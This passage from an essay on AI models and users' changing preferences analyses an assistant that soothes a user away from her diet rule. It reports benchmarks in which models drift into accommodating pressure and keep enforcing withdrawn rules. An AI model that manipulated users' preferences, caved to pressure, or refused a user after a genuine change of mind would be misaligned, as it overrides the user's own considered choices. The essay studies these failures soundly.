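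None of these sums includes the rule. The scores would be the same if Alice had disliked fast food in March without ever asking anyone to refuse it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can only indirectly express a person's wishes about being influenced, through her scores for what happens. The scores would also be the same whether Alice had a lapse after the third evening or changed her mind.

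### Why learning from behavior favors the tempted self

A real assistant has to estimate Alice's scores, and much of its evidence is what she orders. If she craves fast food and orders it on seven evenings out of ten, most of the data will reflect her preferences while craving, and a system that assumes people mostly choose what they want will conclude that she wants fast food.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) tried to correct for this. They imagined a person walking to lunch in a town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut store. On two days out of three, the person eats donuts. On the other days, the person reaches the café by a longer route that avoids passing one of the donut stores. A model that allows only for random mistakes infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the longer route as a mistake.

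Evans and colleagues' model also covers people who give in to nearby temptations, including those who foresee this and plan around it, for whom the detour makes sense. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, although they chose donuts on two of the three days. When the researchers showed the same three walks to 50 people, 54% chose the café as the person's preference. Both figures are close to even, so they mainly suggest that the most frequent choice needn't be the preferred one.

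Alice's rule is like the detour, because it makes sense only if she expects to be tempted and would rather not give in. A system that learns from her orders but ignores the rule discards some of its best evidence. Still, Evans and colleagues assume that what someone would choose without temptation is what she really prefers. That assumption already favors resolved Alice, so Carroll and colleagues list the method under privileged reward.

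Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that for people who discount the future inconsistently, as in present bias, behavior alone generally doesn't provide enough information about their preferences to identify the right policy. Different preferences can produce the same choices, so more behavioral data won't necessarily help.

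A well-meaning company can go wrong in this way even if it has no interest in selling more burgers. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

In their model, a user looks at one item after another. After each item, her reflective side still wants more with probability q. Her impulsive side grabs the next item with probability p, whether or not she has had enough. An item she wants is worth v on average, and W is what she could have gained by doing something else instead. The averages for a visit are:

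items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first part covers the items she wants and the second covers those she views after she would like to stop. With v = 2 and W = 1, to take easy numbers, the results are:

| q (still wants more) | p (can't stop) | Items viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
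| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A platform that measures only how long people stay can't distinguish the last two rows, although one user has gained nothing and the other has had an excellent time. If the platform makes its content any harder to put down than in the fourth row, the user foresees a loss and stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only p, the content that keeps people longest always leaves them with zero benefit. In the model, the platform's only goal is its users' welfare, but it mistakenly measures welfare by use.

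They allow that some tempting content is more like salad, and that refilling that bowl is fine. Like Evans and colleagues, they also treat the reflective side's preferences as the person's actual ones. An assistant has one advantage over the host, because Alice can tell it to take the bowl away, as she did when she made her rule.

### Governing the change itself

In *Constructive Alignment*, a paper for a January 2026 workshop on machine ethics, Kanwal and Tran argue that developers should worry less about which version of a user to satisfy and more about how their systems change people. They start from the claims that preferences come in layers, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to values, that all the layers change, and that people form preferences partly through interaction, including with AI. They criticize ParetoUD because doing nothing always passes its test, so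 it would probably often recommend doing nothing.

Kanwal and Tran would have a system maximize its best estimate of the user's well-being within five limits, which they call meta-preferences:

- Inner coherence: the total conflict between the user's layers of preference stays below a set level.
- Reflective endorsement: the user, as she is at the end, doesn't much regret what happened.
- Bounded influence: her preferences don't move too far or too fast from where they would have been under some baseline.
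- Epistemic integrity: the factual beliefs behind her preferences don't become less accurate.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

The assistant that soothes Alice is a fair test because any theory of this kind should rule it out. Inner coherence fails this test because Alice's wants and goals agree once she has stopped worrying, and an assistant that reminded her of her rule would create more conflict. Kanwal and Tran would prefer to settle such conflicts in favor of the deeper commitment, but the measures they suggest show only how much the layers disagree.

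Reflective endorsement doesn't stop it either, because by the tenth evening Alice is happy with her burgers and, if she regrets anything, regrets the salads. Judging by the user's last mental state has the same weakness as final reward, although here it is one of five limits.

The epistemic integrity limit works better. It applies if the assistant falsely tells Alice that her cholesterol is nothing to worry about, because her beliefs become less accurate. An assistant would be harder to catch if it said only true things, such as that one burger does little harm, or if it changed the subject whenever she mentioned her health.

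It is unclear which choice gives Alice more empowerment. Refusing to order the burger removes an option tonight, but ordering it makes it harder for her to bind herself in future, an option she might also want to keep.

That leaves bounded influence, which seems designed for the purpose. Count one unit for each evening on which Alice's state differs from what it would have been under the baseline. A third assistant, which helps her stay resolved for all ten evenings as she asked, makes a useful comparison:

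| What the assistant does | Baseline: no assistant | Baseline: a dietitian who keeps her resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Soothes her, so that she switches after evening 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Leaves her alone, so that she switches after evening 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Helps her stay resolved throughout | 7 | 0 |

When influence is measured against having no assistant, the help Alice asked for counts as more than three times as much influence as the soothing, so any limit loose enough to permit the help would also permit the soothing. With the dietitian as the baseline, the soothing counts as more influence than the help, and any limit below 7 would allow only the help.

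Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline depends on the setting, and suggest that for education it might be a human tutor. They concede that a baseline of no intervention guards against manipulation but works poorly in cases such as addiction. They also leave the baseline, the limits and the measures as open questions, so their proposal is better read as a list of decisions for the designer. Alice's case depends almost entirely on the choice of baseline. The dietitian is the right comparison if Alice had a lapse after the third evening, but if she changed her mind, the dietitian was the one interfering.

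## Telling a change of mind from a lapse

A dietitian who knew Alice could probably tell whether she had changed her mind or lapsed by talking to her for a few minutes. An assistant can talk to her too, but it has to decide how far to believe her answers. Lang (2025) calls this the Anchoring Problem in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, which is about AI advisers that aim to help people live better by their own standards. Such an adviser can "drop anchor", stubbornly preserving the values the user started with, or "chase the horizon", following whatever the user values or aspires to at present. An adviser that always dropped anchor would hold Alice to her rule long after she had outgrown it, and one that always chased the horizon would abandon the rule whenever she got hungry.

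### Two models of the user

Lang imagines that the adviser learns about its user from questionnaires, interviews and data such as her purchases. It builds one model of her as she is now and another of her aspirational self, the person she would like to be. It then gives the advice it expects to do most to narrow the gap between the two, and it can revise both models as she changes.

Suppose that she is staying with a generous host who offers her a meat dish, and she asks the adviser whether to eat it. According to its models, she is a lapsed vegetarian who wants to be a vegetarian again, so it advises her to decline. She replies that she doesn't recognize herself in this description and doesn't hold those values. Lang gives three possible explanations:

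- The models were wrong. She never had this aspiration, or the adviser described it too crudely.
- She has changed. The models were right once and now need revising.
- She is rationalizing. The models are still right, but weakness of will or poor self-knowledge leads her to deny it.

If a user is honest and knows herself well, the adviser can tell from her wording whether its model of her was wrong (she "never" held the value) or she has really changed (she "no longer" holds it). But a user who is rationalizing will also say one of these things.

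Lang discusses a utilitarian, someone who thinks people should do whatever does the most good. When an adviser tells this man to give his spare money away, he decides that utilitarianism asks too much. He may have discovered that he was never fully a utilitarian, or he may be looking for a way to keep his money. Lang thinks an adviser should be suspicious of such reversals, because living up to one's values often feels unbearably hard at the time. The suspicion is reasonable, but the hardship of keeping a commitment can also be a good reason to give it up. If Alice says that her diet makes her miserable, it matters whether she has felt that way for weeks or only this evening.

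### Acting against one's better judgment

Lang takes his account of lapses from the philosopher Agnes Callard, who has written about akrasia, or intentionally acting against one's better judgment. In an interview with Richard Marshall, she gives the example of a dieter who eats a cookie even though she knows she would be better off not eating it. The usual explanation is that the dieter acts on a reason, the taste, that she has already judged weaker than her health. Callard objects that this explanation counts the taste twice. The dieter already considered it when she concluded that she shouldn't eat the cookie, so it can't count again in favor of eating it.

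One could reply that an outweighed reason is still a reason. Callard instead proposes that the dieter has two points of view whose reasons she can't add together, and calls this intrinsic conflict. Lang contrasts it with having one day in a town with superb hiking and a superb orchestra. The visitor can't do both, but can love both Beethoven and mountains. In an intrinsic conflict, each point of view hides the other, much as people can see the duck-rabbit drawing as either animal but not as both at once. When Alice is thinking about her health, the taste of a burger seems irrelevant, but when she has the menu open, it seems to be all that matters.

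One point of view is usually dominant, meaning the person endorses it when she deliberates, and she lapses when she acts from the other. Callard thinks people can resolve such conflicts through aspiration, the work of coming to care about something they don't yet fully value. For example, a student who wants to love classical music may listen partly to get a good grade, and feel embarrassed that the grade matters to her. Callard calls the student's reasons proleptic, meaning they reflect both what moves her now and the values she is trying to acquire.

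If Alice made her rule as an aspirant, hoping to become someone who doesn't much want burgers, then wanting one tonight is to be expected and isn't evidence that she has given up. Lang therefore recommends that the adviser support the dominant point of view by default. But he allows that the weaker point of view may be the beginning of a new aspiration, since otherwise nobody's values would change. One evening isn't enough to tell which way Alice is moving. Months of stored conversations might be, if she overrides the rule more often and regrets it less over time, although someone slowly sliding into a bad habit would leave much the same record.

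Lang also suggests looking at how the user feels. Inner conflict, or a sense of having betrayed herself, points to a lapse, while feeling estranged from the old aspiration points to a real change. This test will miss some lapses. *What in the world is weakness of will?* distinguishes acting against one's best judgment from revising a resolution too readily, and suggests that the two typically go together. In cases of judgment shift, however, a person revises her resolution too readily without acting against her judgment at the time. If temptation has convinced Alice that the burger is a good idea, she may feel no conflict, and the test would then mistake her lapse for a change of mind.

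Under Holton's definition, revising an intention is weakness of will only if the revision is unreasonable. *Weakness of will as intention-violation* emphasizes that this makes weakness of will a normative matter and not just a psychological one. So an assistant could know everything about Alice's state of mind and still have to judge whether her reasons for dropping the rule were good enough.

### Huckleberry Finn's lapse

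Sometimes the apparent lapse is the better judgment. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck, a boy from slave-owning Missouri, is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery when he begins to feel that he is wronging Jim's owner. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Two men hunting for runaways ask him whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't. He says "He's white" and despises himself for being weak.

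Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, points out that Huck has principles and arguments for following his conscience and handing Jim over, and only a feeling for his friend against it. Bennett concludes that people should check their principles against their sympathies, though the sympathies shouldn't always win. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly goes further in a passage from *Unprincipled Virtue* quoted in the blog post *Rational Akrasia* (2009), arguing that people are sometimes more rational when they act against their best judgment than when they follow it. On her reading, Huck has come to perceive Jim as a person, although he has never consciously drawn that conclusion.

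An adviser who went by Huck's stated values would have urged him to turn Jim in. An assistant could make a similar mistake with food. A user who is starving herself might tell her assistant to refuse to order her dinner, then "give in" one night and ask for pasta. Her request would look just like Alice's, an appetite going against a firm rule, and the assistant should order the pasta.

Clarke (2020) replies in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* that Huck's feelings are less reliable than Bennett and Arpaly suppose. Late in the novel, Jim is held in a cabin from which Huck and Tom Sawyer could easily free him, but Tom prefers to stage an elaborate escape like the ones in his adventure stories. Huck goes along with this for three weeks. The boys fill the cabin with rats and snakes, and Huck shows no concern for what this does to Jim. Clarke concludes that people need conscious deliberation to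 overcome bad moral assumptions. If he is right, Huck needed to talk the matter through with someone who would question his principles as well as his feelings.

### Co-reasoning

Lang proposes roughly this kind of conversation as a remedy, and calls it co-reasoning. The adviser and the user discuss whether she has changed, and each gives reasons that the other can examine. The adviser contributes its record of her past behavior, and she contributes what she knows about her feelings and what has been happening in her life. The adviser presumes she still holds her earlier values unless something has changed. It might ask the former utilitarian what he was thinking when it suggested he give his money away, why the theory no longer seems right to him, and whether he has ever met a demand that seemed too great.

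The adviser may ask for more justification when a change is abrupt, significant and poorly explained than when it is small and has an obvious cause. The user only has to justify her claim to have changed, not defend her new values. Alice would easily meet this standard by saying "My blood tests came back clear, and I've been thinking about this since Monday", but not by saying "I just don't care about that any more" twenty minutes after asking for a salad recipe.

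Lang says that the adviser should not veto or coerce. It may only decline to revise its models, and if the evidence is unclear, it should wait for more. An adviser can wait, since the question can stay open for weeks. But if Alice has asked an assistant to order her dinner, waiting until she explains herself amounts to refusing. So co-reasoning also needs a rule for conversations that end without agreement, and Lang, who is concerned with advice, doesn't supply one.

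Significant changes of mind also probably should not face a heavier burden of proof. They may be rarer than small ones, but an assistant can do the most harm by rejecting them. Such a burden would have required the most explanation from Brenda, Pettigrew's atheist who found God in front of the *Pietà*, when she most needed someone to believe her.

### How much people's reasons reveal

Co-reasoning assumes that people's explanations are good evidence of whether they have changed. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) gives reason to doubt this. The researchers asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements, then to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. Before the reading, the researchers used a hidden paper slip to reverse two of the statements, so that someone who wanted to forbid mass surveillance of email now appeared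 to want to permit it. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments earlier.

If people can defend a view they never held, a hungry person can surely justify ordering a burger. A heavier burden of proof might then mainly favor people who argue well. A lawyer would get her fast food sooner than someone who was tired or typing in a second language, whether or not either had changed her mind. Survey answers are presumably easier to change than a rule someone has lived with for months, and participants noticed more of the reversals when they had expressed stronger views. Even so, they missed nearly a third of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale.

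Sincere people may also struggle to explain themselves. Callard's music student can't explain to her own satisfaction what she expects to get from her class. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, doubts that this calls for a special theory of reasons. He used to hate running but made himself do it and came to love it. He thinks ordinary reasons, which shifted as running got easier, explain the change. He also argues that people can't explain most of their goals well. The student can at least say that music seems valuable to her and that people she respects love it, and he thinks this is enough to make sense of what she is doing. By that standard, an assistant should accept a rough explanation from Alice, since people can't fully explain most of what they do.

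Lang accepts that a user may be unable to say why she feels differently today. In that case, he thinks the adviser should put off updating its models, which would leave Alice's rule in force.

The adviser may also shape what it claims to detect, which Lang calls the interference problem. A user who thinks the adviser knows her better than she knows herself may accept a false description and then grow to fit it. Lang expects the risk to be high for someone who consults the adviser constantly and trusts it as automatically as Otto trusts his notebook. But constant use and automatic trust are also two of the features that made the notebook a good candidate for being part of Otto's mind.

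Experiments with falsified answers suggest that a false record can change what people remember saying. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people who had accepted falsified versions of their own answers later remembered 68% of those answers as matching the false version or as closer to it. They also gave an answer that differed from their original one for 19% of the unaltered statements. If an assistant tells Alice "you said you wanted to give up fast food" when she had said something milder, she could therefore come to remember a commitment she never made.

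This effect has limits. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered people's answers to a political survey during a Swedish election, and participants detected no more than 22% of the changes. But Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tried a similar method in Argentina and found no effect on voting intentions. Their participants were also less confident about altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. An assistant might therefore learn something by asking Alice how sure she is, as well as asking for her reasons.

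### How often people contradict themselves

People can also give different answers at different times without having changed their minds or lapsed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and the chance of rejecting the organ. Each person judged 60 pairs in each of three to five sessions, which were about two days apart on average. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognize them.

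When people saw the same pair repeatedly, on average 6% to 20% of their answers, depending on the pair, differed from the one they gave most often. Tossing a coin would give about 34% to 38%, so the participants' choices about who should get a kidney were far from random but not consistent. They changed their answers more often on pairs they found difficult.

These figures understate how often two particular answers will conflict. If a person gives her less common answer 20% of the time, independently on each occasion, any two of her answers will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). At 6%, they will differ about 11% of the time. So a mismatch between an old statement and a new one is weak evidence that a person's values have changed. It is equally weak evidence of temptation, since these people's answers about kidneys varied when nothing was tempting them.

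Keswani and colleagues did find signs that people's priorities shifted in ways noise wouldn't explain. They fitted a simple model of each person's priorities to each session, and models from sessions further apart agreed less. If the differences were only noise, sessions a day apart would disagree as much as sessions a week apart. The correlation was weak, at −0.12, and a shift of this kind need not be a change of mind. Many participants relied on fewer considerations as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case an AI system should arguably ignore the shift, or working out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow the shift. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't settle this, even when collected repeatedly, and they recommend asking people for their reasons, which brings back the problems with Lang's remedy.

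The study lasted only days, and its participants were laypeople making decisions about imaginary strangers. Alice knows much more about her own dinner and may be more consistent about it. But noise can affect her rule as well as her request. She stated the rule only once, and she might have chosen a milder one the day before.

### Refusing, obeying or asking

An assistant that can't be certain can still act sensibly on a rough probability. Suppose that refusing Alice after a real change of mind costs 10, because it overrules her about her own life, and that obeying her during a lapse costs 3. Asking her costs 1, for the nuisance, and her answer settles the matter. If p is the chance that she has really changed her mind, the average costs are:

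- Refuse: 10 × p
- Obey: 3 × (1 − p)
- Ask: 1

Asking is better than refusing when 10p is more than 1, so when p is above 0.1. It is better than obeying when 3(1 − p) is more than 1, so when p is below 2/3. Asking is therefore the best option when p is between 0.1 and 2/3.

| Chance of a real change | Refuse | Obey | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.85 | 1 | Refuse |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.7 | 1 | Refuse or ask |
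| 0.23 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 1 | Ask |
| 2/3 | 6.7 | 1 | 1 | Obey or ask |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.3 | 1 | Obey |

An assistant that couldn't ask would have to switch from refusing to obeying when p, the probability that Alice has really changed her mind, reaches about 0.23. It should therefore order the burger even if a lapse is three times as likely as a real change. This follows from the assumption that wrongly overruling Alice is more than three times as bad as wrongly indulging her. Someone who rates both mistakes at 3 would have the assistant ask only when p is between 1/3 and 2/3.

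The least realistic assumption is that her answer settles the matter. Suppose that people who have really changed their minds fail to convince the assistant 20% of the time, and that people who are lapsing talk it round 50% of the time. The average cost of asking becomes:

1 + (0.2 × 10 × p) + (0.5 × 3 × (1 − p)) = 2.5 + 0.5p

With these error rates, asking is never the best choice. Even at p = 0.23, where it compares best with the alternatives, it costs about 2.6, while refusing and obeying each cost 2.3. If the error rates fall to 10% and 30%, asking is best when p is between about 0.19 and 0.35. In general, with these costs, asking can be best at some value of p only if the two error rates add up to less than about 57%. If the assistant asks the same question every Friday, it may be hard to keep the total that low, because Alice will learn which answers work.

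For P, the man with bipolar disorder, the harm from obeying him during a manic episode might be 100. If the other figures stayed the same and his answers were reliable, asking him would be best whenever the chance that he had really changed his mind was between 0.1 and 0.99. But P can sound convincing when he is manic, and an assistant can't assess his capacity as a clinician would, so it would do better to ask the person he named when he was well.

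The assistant also has to estimate p. A sensible estimate would reflect how often events such as an illness or a new job change people's preferences, how long ago Alice made the rule, and what she has said since. If the assistant puts p at 0.3 when it is really 0.05, it will question her every time she wants a burger, when a plain refusal would have been better for her.

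## How current assistants weigh old statements against new requests

To estimate the chance that Alice has changed her mind, an assistant needs a rough idea of how often people do. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) reports data on a closely related question. Over 13 weeks, 160 people answered seven surveys. Each time, they rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale, described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, and rated six preferences the plan might affect. At the next survey, they said whether they had done it and rated the same six preferences again.

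The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By this measure, 17.5% of the 470 events that went ahead changed someone's preferences. That share depends heavily on the threshold, rising to 45.7% at two points and falling to 6.6% at four.

The chance that any particular preference changed is lower. After the events that counted, an average of 2.61 of the six ratings had moved that far, which gives:

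0.175 × (2.61 / 6) ≈ 0.08

The true figure is a little higher, because this one excludes events after which only one rating, or all six, changed. So if an assistant knows only that Alice has been through something relevant to her diet, it might start with an estimate of about 8% and raise it when she asks for a burger.

Even that is a rough guide. Li, Paranjape and colleagues don't compare the 17.5% with a similar figure for plans that fell through, so some of the change may be the ordinary inconsistency that people showed when choosing who should get a kidney. Nearly all the participants were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. They were also rating tastes and priorities, which people may drop more easily than a rule they made on purpose.

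### Clinging to an outdated preference

Li, Paranjape and colleagues used these data to build a test of whether assistants notice such changes. Language models wrote six months of conversation for each of 360 imaginary users, about as much text per user as a 400-page book. From time to time a life event changes several of a user's preferences. The user mentions the event but doesn't say at that point what her new preferences are. In each of the 4,245 questions, the assistant must pick which of five replies would suit the user best. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits the old preference.

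One user, who runs a restaurant, likes comforting stories after a breakup in September. By December she has been through a fire and won an award, and she prefers step-by-step plans, according to the answer key. The night before a radio debate, she asks for a "confidence jolt". The right reply is a three-step plan, not an inspiring story that fits her outdated preference.

The best of the 25 models on the full test, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing, partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without seeing the history. As a result, the reply that looks best at first sight is often wrong.

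All 25 models chose the outdated reply more often than they would have if their errors were evenly spread, but the average excess was small. The outdated reply made up 29.2% of wrong answers, against an expected 25%, and accuracy was only 2.7 points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones. Most of the excess came from the 981 questions written by OpenAI's o3, where the outdated reply made up 38.2% of wrong answers. The share was 25.7% on questions by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% on those by Gemini 3 Flash. So across the full test, the models had more trouble identifying the user's preferences at all than setting aside outdated ones.

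A smaller experiment with two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, provides stronger evidence that assistants keep using outdated preferences. On 200 questions about changed preferences, GPT-6 Astra got 28.5% right and Gemini 4 Argon got 63.5%. Cutting the history down to the relevant conversations didn't help, with scores of 27.0% and 58.0%. With the shorter history, more than half of each model's wrong answers were the outdated reply (76 of 146 for GPT-6 Astra and 47 of 84 for Gemini 4 Argon).

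The researchers then added one sentence in which the user says that her preference has changed and what it is now. This raised the scores by 22 and 11 points. A paraphrase that never named the new preference worked nearly as well, so the models weren't just matching words. GPT-6 Astra chose the right reply only about half the time, even after the user had stated her new preference.

If Alice mentions in June that her blood tests came back clear, but says nothing about her diet, her assistant may well keep enforcing her diet rule. It is more likely to stop if she says that the rule no longer applies. Searching her history may not help, because a conversation about blood tests might not mention burgers. Li, Paranjape and colleagues tried a standard keyword search, which found the conversation about the relevant life event for 18.5% of questions, slightly less often than picking the same number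 of conversations at random would have.

But it is less clear that an assistant should drop a rule because of an inference. Three people read the life-event conversations for 60 of the questions and chose the preference that best described the user afterward. The majority agreed with the answer key 86.7% of the time, and all three did 70% of the time. That is good enough for choosing between a story and a plan, but it seems too low for cancelling an instruction that Alice meant to bind her, when the assistant could ask whether she still wants it. The test doesn't let the model ask, because it has to pick one of the five replies.

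### Giving way to an immediate preference

An assistant can also abandon a user's goal because she keeps pushing for something else. Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested for this in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. They used GoalPref-Bench, a set of 250 scenarios in which someone has a long-term goal but strongly prefers something now that would undermine it. For example, a person might want to avoid injury but prefer extreme workouts.

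One copy of Qwen3 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, played the assistant, and another copy played the user. The researchers instructed the simulated user to resist any advice that took effort, insist that the preference was fine and ask for shortcuts. After each of the ten rounds, GPT-4o mini judged whether the assistant was still serving the goal or had begun to accommodate the preference.

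The odds that the assistant accommodated the preference rose by about 42% with each round. At that rate, an assistant that accommodated it 1% of the time in the first round would do so about 19% of the time by the tenth, and one that started at 10% would reach about 72%.

In a second version, the assistant also received a short description of the user's background and personality, which made no detectable difference. In a third, the user also argued from personal experience, and the odds of the assistant giving way were roughly 4.6 times as high as in the plain version. This is discouraging for Alice, because her excuses on a hungry evening are likely to be personal too.

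Knowing more about a user doesn't always make a model more compliant. Kelley and Riedl compared single replies from nine models, with and without a description of the user. When users asked for personal advice, eight of the nine models challenged the framing of the problem more often with the description than without it. In debates, the description generally made models more open to the user's view. Kelley and Riedl attribute this difference to the model's role, arguing that it behaves more independently as an adviser than as a peer. They class the goal scenarios as peer conversations, like the debates, although an assistant helping someone reach a goal sounds more like an adviser.

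There are several reasons to be cautious about the ten-round result. It comes from a single model, and Qwen models were among the most likely of the nine to validate users' feelings, so other models may drift less. The assistant's instructions also told it to consider the user's "immediate concerns" and listed reasons why agreeing would please her, so some of the drift may have come from following instructions. Finally, the judge had to mark a reply as accommodating the preference if the assistant stopped pushing for difficult steps. A sensible friend would also stop pushing before the tenth refusal, because by then the user has given fairly good evidence of what she wants, even if it isn't what she would want on reflection.

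A model might also lean toward the present or the future for reasons unrelated to the user. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on choices between small sums at different times, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, then instructed them to be present-oriented or future-oriented. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok 3 mini shifted by nearly the most the test could register, and some models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to think of the future.

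DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok 3 mini also leaned toward the future when told to answer as an AI. An assistant that showed the same leaning in its work might side with Alice's rule for reasons unrelated to Alice. But the models in this experiment weren't choosing on anyone's behalf, the stakes were a few cents, and newer models may behave differently.

### Stale and misapplied memories

The same model can fail to follow a user's current rules and still follow rules the user has withdrawn. *StateWise* (2026), a study of how models follow rules that users change during a conversation, reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, followed 79% of the rules still in force. The share fell from 89% in its first reply to 65% in its eighth. After users had withdrawn rules, the model still acted on them in 11% of replies, counting only rules it was unlikely to follow by chance. Asking it to write out the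 current rules before each reply made both problems worse. Such an assistant could fail to follow Alice's rule on Friday, then apply it on Saturday after she had cancelled it.

Larger models with separate memory systems also use outdated information. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) deducts points when an answer relies on something the user has since corrected or withdrawn. For six memory systems, the average deduction grew from 18.2 points with a week of conversations to 29.5 with three months, on a 300-point scale that combines three tasks. The researchers also examined 25 bad recommendations and attributed 16 to outdated memories. In one case, the system suggested a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction.

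Most of these tests are about what users like, whereas Alice's rule is about how the assistant should treat her. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied preferences closer to hers, such as whether an assistant should ask before acting and how much it should explain. Four simulated users, based on television characters, used an assistant for 99 sessions over four months, and each changed five such preferences after something went wrong. The study tested four language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with four memory systems.

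When the researchers told the models outright what the user wanted, they almost always chose correctly. Working from memory, they did much worse:

| What the model had | Right choice at the end | Right both before and after a change |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 49.6% | 11.2% |
| Three systems that search stored notes or messages | about 50% | 10.8% to 15.0% |
| A summary file that the model reads in full | 59.2% | 25.4% |
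| The correct preference | 96% to 100% | 98.3% |

Random choice would have scored 45.2% in the first column. In one case that Li, Chen and colleagues examined, all four systems had stored the user's complaint about an unrequested reminder, but only the summary file showed it to the model when the question came up again. So it seems safer for an assistant to keep a rule like Alice's where the model always reads it than to rely on a search. But with the summary file, models tended to carry a preference from work into personal life, or the other way round.

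Models can also apply a stored preference to a request it has nothing to do with. For example, an assistant might refuse to order a burger for Alice's nephew because of a preference she stated about her own diet. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help him sleep. People correctly set aside irrelevant preferences like this 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and the small Qwen2.5-7B 6%. The researchers conclude that more capable models are worse at this, but the smallest model did worst, and four models are too few to establish a trend.

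Finally, an assistant may know what a user wants and still fail to act on it. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that place delivery orders, choose restaurants and book travel for 56 simulated users whose preferences shift over time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed about 50% of the tasks with the full history and 45% with notes it had kept itself. Even when the researchers supplied the correct preferences, the best families of models averaged just over 50%.

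The agents were also bad at noticing when they needed more information. Claude models averaged 27.4% on tasks where they first had to ask the user or look something up, compared with 46.0% on the other tasks. An assistant won't ask Alice whether she has changed her mind unless it notices that she might have.

### What simulated users leave out

Apart from the surveys, nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated users. Researchers have good reason to use them, because following real people for months is slow and expensive, and real conversations rarely show when or why a preference changed. With simulated users, researchers have this information because they or a language model decided it.

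A simulated user's preference is an entry in a file. If the entry is changed to step-by-step plans, that is what she now prefers, and she can't be mistaken, tired or hungry. Every change in *HorizonBench* is designed to be a change of mind, so the test can't measure whether a model mistakes a lapse for a change of mind. The user in Kelley and Riedl's scenarios is closer to a tempted person, but we don't learn whether she was grateful the next day for the assistant's firmness. Real users can also close the app, and simulations in which the user must object for ten rounds reveal little about how soon real users would leave.

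Using models as judges adds some error. Uddin and colleagues checked their judges against people and found 88.3% agreement, which is reasonable for deciding whether an answer mentions an old preference. Kelley and Riedl relied on earlier research showing that such judges tend to agree with people. In Chen and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 both played the users and graded the agents, so a blind spot in that model could affect both. Judges can assess whether a reply fits a given preference, but even better ones wouldn't solve the larger problem of deciding which preference it should fit.

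### Users who asked to be refused

None of the tests described here includes a user who asked in advance to be refused. Most of them treat the newest preference as correct, and GoalPref-Bench treats the goal as correct, so they would give Alice's assistant conflicting marks when she tells it to disregard her rule and order the burger:

| Test | What counts as correct | What would score well with Alice |
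|---|---|---|
| Li, Paranjape and colleagues | The preference that follows from the latest life event | Unclear, since a craving is not a life event |
| *StateWise* | The rules the user hasn't withdrawn | Ordering the burger |
| Uddin and colleagues | The latest version of what the user has said | Ordering the burger |
| Chen and colleagues | The user's current preferences | Probably ordering the burger |
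| Kelley and Riedl | The long-term goal | Continuing to argue for the diet |

Training an assistant to do well on the middle three tests would teach it to always accept a user's withdrawal of an earlier statement, while training it on GoalPref-Bench would teach it never to give weight to a user's objections. Neither would teach it to distinguish a change of mind from a lapse.

A test based on Alice's case could put the same final message after two different histories. In one, her blood tests have come back clear, and in the other, she has just had a bad day at work. An assistant that always obeyed the message would get half of these cases right, as would one that always refused, so an assistant could do better only by using the history. The test should also give credit for asking the user, and include some rules that harm the users who made them, such as a rule made by someone who is starving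 herself.

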